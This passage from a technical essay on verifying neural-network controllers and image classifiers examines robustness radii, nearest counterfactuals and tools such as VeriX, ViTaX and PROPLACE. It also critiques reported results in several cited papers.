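Yang and colleagues read too much into another breakpoint. When they raise the lower limit on the latency ratio, the safety property starts to hold at 98.07, and they conclude that Aurora cuts its rate only when latency is very high. But the breakpoint marks where Aurora cuts its rate in every state that the property covers. Below it, a single exception is enough for "falsified", and Aurora may still cut its rate almost everywhere. (As printed, the range for the latency ratio ends at 1.01, so above that value it contains no states at all. The upper limit is probably a misprint.)

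A controller can fail a test that compares pairs of states. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei and colleagues give a verifier two copies of the same network. One receives any state in a given range, and the other receives that state with a small change. A monotonicity property might require that a rise in throughput never lowers the video quality, while a robustness property requires that a small change in any direction never changes the action much. The verifier has to prove the property for every starting state in the range, so nobody has to choose which states to test.

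A robustness property of this kind has to tolerate some change in the output. A continuous controller that sometimes speeds up and sometimes slows down has states right next to the boundary, where the robustness radius is almost zero. For Aurora, Zangooei and colleagues therefore count a violation only if the output moves from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25, or the reverse, when no input changes by more than 0.01. The small controller passes for all inputs, because input changes of that size move its output by at most 0.03.

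The study used a version of Aurora with nine inputs and larger layers. Over the middle 70% of each input's range, three verifiers each proved the robustness property and two monotonicity properties. Over the full range, one of the verifiers, a mixed-integer solver, found violations of all three properties, and the other two timed out after ten minutes. If the output changes by 0.5 when no input changes by more than 0.01, the absolute slopes of the output with respect to each input must add up to at least 50 somewhere between the two points.

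With nine inputs, "70% coverage" of each input's range is only about 4% of the input space by volume (0.7^9). The missing part may also be the most important. On a quiet network, latency is at its minimum and every packet arrives, so the readings are at the ends of their natural ranges. If the ranges in the test start at those natural limits, the proofs leave out Aurora's most ordinary working conditions.

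The most striking violation came from CMARS, a controller that divides radio capacity between groups of mobile users. Its inputs range from 0 to 1. On a lightly loaded network, changing them by at most 0.001 raised one group's allocation from 3 units to 29, out of 30. CMARS scores each possible allocation and picks the one with the highest score, so a tiny input change can switch it between two very different allocations. The distance to the nearest counterfactual would not show how much the allocation changes, so an engineer also needs to know which decision the counterfactual leads to.

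The tests on Pensieve suggest that a smaller network can be easier to verify while performing about as well. Versions with about 103,000 and 27,000 parameters earned nearly the same reward in training, but the verifier left about 45% fewer queries undecided for the smaller one.

### How radii vary between states

A robustness radius describes a single state, and an average over many states can hide the fragile ones. Under L∞, the small controller's radius is 0.83 at (0.5, 0.5), 0.33 at (1, 1), 0.13 at (1.2, 1.2) and 0.07 at (1, 1.8). The average is 0.34, but two of the four states have much smaller radii. The usual alternative is to choose one distance and count the inputs that are robust to it. Three of the four states are robust at 0.1, and two are at 0.3.

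In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) study the full distribution instead. For each input in a set, they use a verifier to find the critical ε, the largest change to the input for which the network's answer is guaranteed to stay the same. This is the robustness radius, up to the precision of the search.

In earlier work on handwritten digits, these radii roughly followed a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms formed a bell curve. If that held generally, an engineer could calculate a few dozen radii and estimate how many states lie dangerously close to the boundary. But Bosman and colleagues found that it did not hold for most networks trained to resist attacks. Such training still increased the radii in most cases, on both training and test data. For some networks that classify traffic signs or small photographs,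 complete verification took so much computation that they could obtain only imprecise radii.

Bosman, Münz and colleagues compared the distributions of radii for different digits and found significant differences in most cases. A controller's decisions could differ in the same way. For example, "slow down" may be stable in most states while "speed up" is fragile, so it makes sense to report the radii separately for each decision. The smallest radii in each distribution matter most, and for those it is safer to look at the actual states than to rely on a fitted curve.

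### One counterfactual for each feature

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) presents a tool, VeriX, that collects counterfactuals around one input while searching for the local kind of sufficient-feature explanation described earlier. At each step, VeriX lets one more feature vary by up to ε. If the verifier proves that the answer cannot change, VeriX counts the feature as irrelevant and lets it keep varying. If the verifier finds a counterexample, VeriX adds the feature to the explanation and keeps the counterexample as a counterfactual.

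For the small controller at (1, 1) with ε = 0.4, changing x2 alone cannot reverse the decision. If VeriX starts with x2, the explanation is x1, with a counterfactual such as (1.4, 1.4). If VeriX starts with x1, changing x1 alone raises the output to at most −0.2, which does not reverse the decision, so VeriX treats x1 as irrelevant and the explanation is x2. Both explanations satisfy the definition, although x1 has twice the effect of x2.

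VeriX therefore starts with the features that seem to affect the output least. On images of digits, with ε at 5%, this order produced explanations averaging 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. An explanation of 181 pixels can come with up to 181 counterfactuals, one for each pixel.

The verifier may return any counterexample within ε, so these counterfactuals need not lie along the decision boundary, although Wu and colleagues describe them that way. The output at (1.4, 1.4) is 0.2, so that point is already past the boundary. An engineer can find a boundary point by bisecting the line from there back to (1, 1) and running the network at each midpoint, which converges to (4/3, 4/3). This point is also the nearest counterfactual under L∞, but bisection doesn't guarantee that in general.

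Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX to a network that helps an aircraft taxi. From a 27 by 54 pixel greyscale image taken by a camera on the wing, the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline. The output is a number, so the "boundary" is where the estimate has changed by more than an allowed amount. The explanations included the painted lines, but also patches of empty tarmac at the bottom of the image. Wu and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the network has to detect where the centreline is absent as well as where it is present.

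Their conclusion about safety is less convincing. Because ε was 5%, they suggest that a modest change in brightness, such as from the weather, would not compromise taxiing. But VeriX's guarantee holds only while the pixels in the explanation stay fixed, and a change in the weather would alter those too. Every counterfactual it found is within 5% of the original image, yet changes the estimate by more than the allowed amount.

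### From one decision to a whole run

Even a genuine counterfactual may never occur, or may do no harm when it does. The small controller is an example of both. The run described at the start visits only (1, 1), (1.25, 1.25) and (1.5, 1.5), so it reaches neither (4/3, 4/3) nor the nearest counterfactual under L2, (1.4, 1.2). The nearest state in the run at which the controller speeds up is (1.5, 1.5), at an L∞ distance of 0.5, so the robustness radius of 1/3 is a correct but conservative lower bound for the run.

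Suppose both sensors read 0.1 too high for a single step at (1.25, 1.25). The controller receives (1.35, 1.35) and speeds up instead of slowing down, so the measurements fall to 1 instead of rising to 1.5. They reach 1.5 two steps later than they would have without the error, and the usual cycle resumes.

Zangooei and colleagues point out that impossible states do not undermine a proof about single decisions. Like the impossible transitions discussed earlier, they only cause false alarms. For example, one of Yang and colleagues' robustness tests on Aurora lowers the send ratio from 1 to an impossible 0.95 and returns "falsified".

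Whether a wrong action leads to an accident depends on what happens next. Take a simplified taxiing aircraft that is p metres from the centreline. At each step, the controller removes one fifth of the estimated distance. If the estimate is wrong by e metres, the new distance is

p − 0.2 (p + e) = 0.8 p − 0.2 e.

If an aircraft starts on the centreline, a single 3-metre estimation error moves it 0.6 metres to the side, and after five more steps with correct estimates it is 0.2 metres off. If the same error occurs in every image, the aircraft drifts until it is 3 metres off. A verifier that checks one image at a time gives the same answer in both cases.

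If the error never exceeds 0.5 metres, the formula also guarantees that an aircraft starting within 0.5 metres of the centreline stays within 0.5 metres for the whole run. In the six images that Wu and colleagues print, the estimates are off by 0.02 to 0.20 metres, well inside that limit. But the guarantee needs an error bound for every image the camera could take during the run, and those images depend on where earlier actions have taken the aircraft. Proofs about the surroundings of six images don't provide that bound. An engineer would also need a model of what the camera sees from each position, which is probably the hardest part to get right.

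For systems with simple equations of motion, reachability analysis can cover whole runs by calculating which states the system can reach at each step. Yang and colleagues used it on Tora, a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside, whose controller must keep it within a safe region. Networks trained with their method, a competing method and ordinary training all earned an average reward of −50.00 over 100 test runs each, but only those trained with their method passed verification. They list the others as falsified, but reachability tools usually overestimate the set of reachable states somewhat, so a failed check does not prove that the cart leaves the safe region.

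## Whether the nearest change explains the verdict

The small controller slows down at (1, 1) but not at (4/3, 4/3), and under L∞ no closer input reverses the decision. Treating this as an explanation of the controller's behaviour relies on four premises:

1. The two inputs differ only in the stated change.
2. That change accounts for the different result.
3. The nearest alternative is the one worth knowing.
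4. The finding holds beyond this exact input and network.

### Changes that do no work

For a single network call, anyone can check the first premise by comparing the two inputs if both are available in full. For Yang and colleagues' searches on Aurora, they are not. The premise also covers only the numbers that the controller receives, not the state of the link they describe.

A network is a fixed function, so (rounding errors aside) a different output must come from the difference in the input. But part of that difference may have no effect on the output. Suppose the small controller is at (1, −1), where the unit for x2 is off. The nearest counterfactual under L∞ is at distance 1, and a solver could return (2, −0.3). Changing x2 back to −1 leaves the output at zero, so the change in x2 contributed nothing, while changing x1 back to 1 lowers the output to −2.

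The engineer can check with little computation whether all the changes are needed. She restores one measurement at a time to its original value, keeps the restoration if the decision stays reversed, and repeats until no other measurement can be restored without undoing the reversal. At (4/3, 4/3), restoring x1 gives −2/3 and restoring x2 gives −1/3. Neither leaves the decision reversed, so both changes are needed.

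### The dispute over adversarial examples

A more serious objection to the second premise is that a tiny change with no meaning for the task can still reverse the output. If an imperceptible change to every pixel makes a network misclassify a stop sign, the change accounts for the new output, but we learn nothing about stop signs from it.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, describe an apparent paradox in which counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, yet only counterfactual explanations seem to explain anything. They attribute the difference to semantics. For example, "income" means something to a loan applicant, but the brightness of one pixel means little to anyone. They conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent.

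The algorithms are also similar. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for finding counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derive upper bounds on how far apart their answers can be.

Others have tried to separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples. Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, names two formal differences, which are how the new output relates to the true label and how strictly the new input must stay close to the original. As *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) summarises his account, an adversarial example is distinctive because the network misclassifies it. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead treats a counterfactual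 as adversarial if no feature has changed by more than ε. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) requires a counterfactual to be realistic and the change to be noticeable to a person. *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) distinguishes the two by whether the purpose is to harm the model or to understand it.

These criteria can classify the same input differently. For Freiesleben, whether (4/3, 4/3) is adversarial depends on what the controller ought to do there. By the size criterion, it is adversarial if ε is 0.4 but not if ε is 0.3. By the purpose criterion, it depends on who is searching. All sides can agree that the change reverses the decision, but they disagree about what else one may conclude from it.

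I think the objection mostly fails for a verdict about the network, because the network's fragility is what needs explaining. A robustness property requires the decision to survive every small change, meaningful or not, so a meaningless change that reverses the decision is the reason for the "falsified" verdict. That answers the engineer's question about the network, though a loan applicant would want to learn about loans instead.

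The reply is weaker when the property concerns the task. Suppose Aurora fails to cut its rate in some state with heavy packet loss, and changing one old latency reading by 0.001 would make it cut the rate. This shows that the state lies next to the decision boundary, but not why the boundary runs through states with heavy loss, which the engineer needs to know to repair the controller.

Whether the nearest change looks meaningful also depends on how the network was trained. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that attacks on undefended models often produce imperceptible noise, while the survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) reports that the same kind of method can produce interpretable counterfactuals on robust models. A nearest change that looks like noise may therefore be a sign that the network needs different training.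 Changes are easier to interpret for controllers with a few hand-picked inputs, because every input has a name and a unit.

### The nearest alternative and the most dangerous one

The nearest way to reverse a decision may not be the one that does the most harm. Suppose the one-input network from the earlier examples, 0.5 x − 1 + 3 ReLU(−x − 0.5), controls speed from a starting state of x = 1. The nearest counterfactual is x = 2, at distance 1. Beyond it the output rises slowly, reaching 1 only at x = 4. On the other side the output reaches zero at x = −1, at distance 2, but then climbs five times as fast and reaches 1 at x = −1.4. If an output of 1 is dangerous, the nearest dangerous input is on the left, at distance 2.4. An engineer who saw only the nearest counterfactual would guard against x rising but not against x falling, which is more dangerous.

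Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, make this argument about traffic signs. In their example, the class nearest to "Stop" is "No Passing", a low-risk mistake, while the dangerous one is "60 kph". Their tool, ViTaX, lets the user name the dangerous class and then works in two steps:

1. It ranks the input features by how strongly each one affects the score of the dangerous class, using the network's gradient.
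2. It uses bisection to find the longest list of top-ranked features that can all change by up to ε, with the rest fixed, while the original class provably keeps a higher score than the dangerous one.

The result is a semifactual, a statement of the form "even if these features change by this much, the network will not choose that class". For the small controller at (1, 1), x1 has the larger slope and comes first in the ranking. With ε = 0.4, changing x1 alone raises the output to at most −0.2, but changing both measurements can raise it to 0.2, so ViTaX returns x1 alone. With ε = 0.6, changing x1 alone can reverse the decision, so ViTaX returns an empty list. x2 alone could change by 0.6 without reversing the decision, but ViTaX does not find this because it only checks lists that start at the top of the ranking.

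Wang and colleagues compared ViTaX with VeriX, the tool by Wu and colleagues that considers every alternative class at once. They used 100 test images from each of two datasets:

| Images | Tool | Features in the explanation | Fidelity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | VeriX | 472 | 0.16 | 700 |
| Digits | ViTaX | 121 | 0.56 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | VeriX | 765 | 0.10 | 1,536 |
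| Traffic signs | ViTaX | 31 | 0.78 | 47 |

The gain in speed is large, but the other two columns overstate ViTaX's advantage. Fidelity measures how far the worst change to the listed features pushes the network towards the chosen class, so a tool that selects features for that class should score higher. The numbers of features are not comparable, because VeriX lists features that must stay fixed and ViTaX lists features that may change. A longer list from ViTaX is therefore a stronger guarantee, yet Wang and colleagues count shorter lists as better. On a smaller digit network, an approximate solver gave lists of 111 features on average and an exact one gave 130, so the less precise proof scored better by this measure.

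The guarantee also covers only the named class. In the experiments, ViTaX proved that certain changes would not make the network classify a sign as the chosen alternative, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the same changes might still make it classify the sign as a third type. For their larger networks, they used a solver from a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis, so those guarantees are probably statistical.

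They also applied ViTaX to the aircraft taxiing network, whose output they describe as a steering angle. The results are five example images with the important pixels highlighted. For small shifts in the output, the highlighted pixels lie on the white lines near the centre, and for larger shifts they lie further ahead. The pattern is sensible, but without measurements it doesn't show how large a camera error the network can withstand before it steers dangerously.

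A counterfactual search can also target a particular output. Carlini and colleagues searched for the nearest image that the network would classify as each of the nine other digits. An engineer could do the same for each wrong action and compare the distances with the harm each action would cause. The ordinary robustness radius is still useful because it is a lower bound on all these distances. For example, the one-input network's output never reaches 0, let alone 1, within a distance of 1 from x = 1. The nearest counterfactual is therefore the right one to use for a guarantee, but it is not always the right one for a diagnosis.

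The third premise has another problem when several alternatives tie for nearest. From x = 0.5, the counterfactuals x = −1 and x = 2 are both 1.5 away, and a solver may return either. The first suggests that x was too high to reverse the decision, and the second that it was too low. The nearest counterfactual is −1 from x = 0.49 and 2 from x = 0.51, so a negligible change in the state reverses the explanation.

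Returning several counterfactuals avoids choosing one arbitrarily. DiCE, as described in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), generates a diverse set. With a verifier, the engineer can exclude a neighbourhood of the first counterfactual and search again, up to a distance slightly above the minimum. If the verifier proves that the remaining region contains no counterfactual, no other kind of change is equally close.

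*Should Counterfactual Explanations Always Be Data Instances?* (2022) questions whether a counterfactual explanation has to be an input, and proposes that relations between features and classes sometimes explain more. For example, around (1, 1), the relation "twice the rise in x1 plus the rise in x2 must reach 1" covers every nearest counterfactual under every distance measure, as long as x1 and x2 stay positive.

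### Other inputs and other networks

The distance to the nearest counterfactual, or radius, at one input gives a lower bound on the radius at nearby inputs, even where the direction to the nearest counterfactual differs. If the radius at one state is r, the radius at any state at distance s from it is at least r − s, because otherwise the first state would have a closer counterfactual. For example, since the radius at (1, 1) is 1/3, the radius at (1.1, 1.1) is at least 0.23.

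A counterfactual generated for one network may not work on another, even one that performs equally well. In *Counterfactual Explanations and Model Multiplicity*, Leofante, Botoeva and Rajani (2023) trained up to five networks on German credit data. The networks had the same structure and accuracy and differed only in their random starting weights. For each network, they generated 50 counterfactuals and tested them on the others. With five networks, 79.2% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method worked on all of them, compared with 19.6% of those from a newer method.

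These percentages correspond to 198 and 49 of the 250 counterfactuals, or almost exactly four batches and one batch of 50. The results for three and four networks follow the same pattern. This suggests that the counterfactuals from one network mostly succeeded or failed together, perhaps because some networks were stricter than others. If so, the experiment is closer to a test of five networks than of 250 counterfactuals, and the percentages could be quite different with other starting weights.

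Leofante and colleagues search for the nearest input that reverses the decision of every network in a set. They run the networks side by side on the same input and use a mixed-integer solver to minimise its L1 distance from the original input. Deciding whether such an input exists within a given distance is NP-complete, as it is for one network, but the solver took about 12 seconds for 50 networks with 20 hidden units each.

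They describe the cost in distance as slight, but it varied a lot:

| Data | One network, heuristic search | Two networks | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Diabetes | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| Air pollution (NO2) | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 |

In the credit results, the distance appears to fall when more networks have to agree. The true minimum over the same inputs cannot fall this way, so the heuristic search probably missed the nearest counterfactuals, and requiring agreement adds more distance than the table suggests. The air pollution networks were only 52% accurate on a two-way decision, so their disagreement is unsurprising.

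This guarantee covers only the networks in the set. To cover networks not yet trained, Jiang, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*, allow every weight and constant to shift by up to δ. Their algorithm, PROPLACE, first finds the nearest counterfactual that works for every network on a list, which initially contains only the original. It then finds the shifted network on which that counterfactual does worst. If the counterfactual fails there, PROPLACE adds that network to the list and repeats both steps.

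Suppose the three numbers in the small controller's output layer, 2, 1 and −4, can each shift by 0.1. PROPLACE's first counterfactual would be (4/3, 4/3). Where both measurements are positive, the worst shifted network computes 1.9 x1 + 0.9 x2 − 4.1, which is −0.37 at that point. The nearest input that works for both the original and this shifted network is about (1.46, 1.46), which increases the distance from 0.33 to 0.46. This input also works under every other allowed shift.

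For an engineer who wants a safety margin, though, 0.46 is too large. The shift that helps a counterfactual most gives 2.1 x1 + 1.1 x2 − 3.9, which reaches zero at a distance of only 0.22. Every shifted controller slows down within 0.22 of (1, 1), and none does at (1.46, 1.46). Between those distances, whether a controller slows down depends on its weights. The safety radius therefore has to shrink to remain valid after retraining, even though a counterfactual has to move farther from the starting state.

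PROPLACE also keeps its counterfactuals plausible by searching only among mixtures of the original input and observed cases that remain valid under every shift. Jiang and colleagues prove that it finds a robust counterfactual whenever at least one such case exists. In tests, they retrained each network 20 times, partly with new data. On average, 49% to 89% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method still worked after retraining, depending on the dataset, compared with 100% for PROPLACE on all four datasets.

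Retraining could change the weights by more than δ, so the guarantee doesn't cover the observed 100%. Another method's counterfactuals for income data also all remained valid after retraining, although none passed the test for every shift up to δ. The experiment includes no exact search for ordinary counterfactuals, so we can't tell from it how much distance the guarantee adds.

None of this is an objection if the engineer only wants to explain a verdict on the deployed controller. The verdict and its explanation both apply to one set of weights, so retraining requires a new proof and a new explanation. The fourth premise matters when someone relies on the counterfactual after the controller changes, for example by writing an override that will stay in place.

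### Counterexamples that are not errors

Even when all four premises hold, the engineer can draw the wrong conclusion, because the property may be at fault instead of the network. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found for image classifiers. In one, a small change makes a handwritten 0 also look like a 6, and the network classifies it as a 6. This violates the robustness property, but a person might well choose the same label.

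To estimate how often this happens, Afzal and colleagues replaced the human expert with a group of other classifiers, nine for digits and thirteen for photographs of objects. They counted a counterexample as a false alarm if roughly 30% of the group agreed with the network's new answer. They report rates of 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for objects, but each figure matches the counts for only one of the three networks tested. Across all the networks, their counts give 5.7% for digits and 3.4% for objects.

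When Afzal and colleagues inspected the 695 counterexamples for one digit network by eye, they classed 79 (11.4%) as false alarms. (They report 12.86%, which doesn't match their counts.) They then loosened the property to accept any answer that the group of classifiers rated as reasonable for the original image. False alarms on this network fell to 22 out of 682, or 3.2%. Across the digit networks, the number of properties the verifier proved rose from 1,572 to 1,682.

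In their counts, when the allowed change per pixel rose from 0.03 to 0.05, the number of genuine errors on digits, as judged by the classifiers, rose from 1,254 to 1,876, but the number of false alarms rose only from 94 to 96. Most false alarms probably come from images that were already ambiguous and close to the boundary. The inputs with the smallest radii may therefore include an unusually large share of cases where the change in the network's answer is justified.

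The same can happen with a controller. If the small controller ought to speed up at (4/3, 4/3), the requirement that it slow down everywhere within 0.4 of (1, 1) is too strict. The smallest shrinkage, 1/15, then shows how to correct the property, and retraining the network to meet the original requirement would make the network worse. A verifier cannot determine whether the network or the property is wrong, but the nearest counterfactual lets the engineer ask someone who knows the system what the controller should do at (4/3, 4/3).

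### Whether engineers diagnose faults better

The case for using nearest counterfactuals to diagnose faults rests on arguments and on measurements of the explanations, such as Groce's scores for an ideal reader. Neither is evidence that people find faults faster. The tests of ViTaX measured fidelity, length, stability and running time, and Wang and colleagues write that studies with domain experts are still needed to show whether its explanations are useful in practice.

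Some of the usual arguments for counterfactuals also apply poorly to engineers. The review *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) notes that researchers have praised them because they describe actions a user can take to change a decision. That helps a loan applicant who can pay off a debt, but an engineer wants to change the controller, not the state of the link.

A direct test would give two groups of engineers the same faulty controllers. One group would see whichever counterexample the verifier returned, and the other would see the nearest counterfactual. Each engineer would write an override, and a verifier could then check how many bad states it misses. An override based on a distant counterexample may miss bad states, and one based on the nearest counterfactual might cover states in which speeding up is correct, so the study should count both mistakes.
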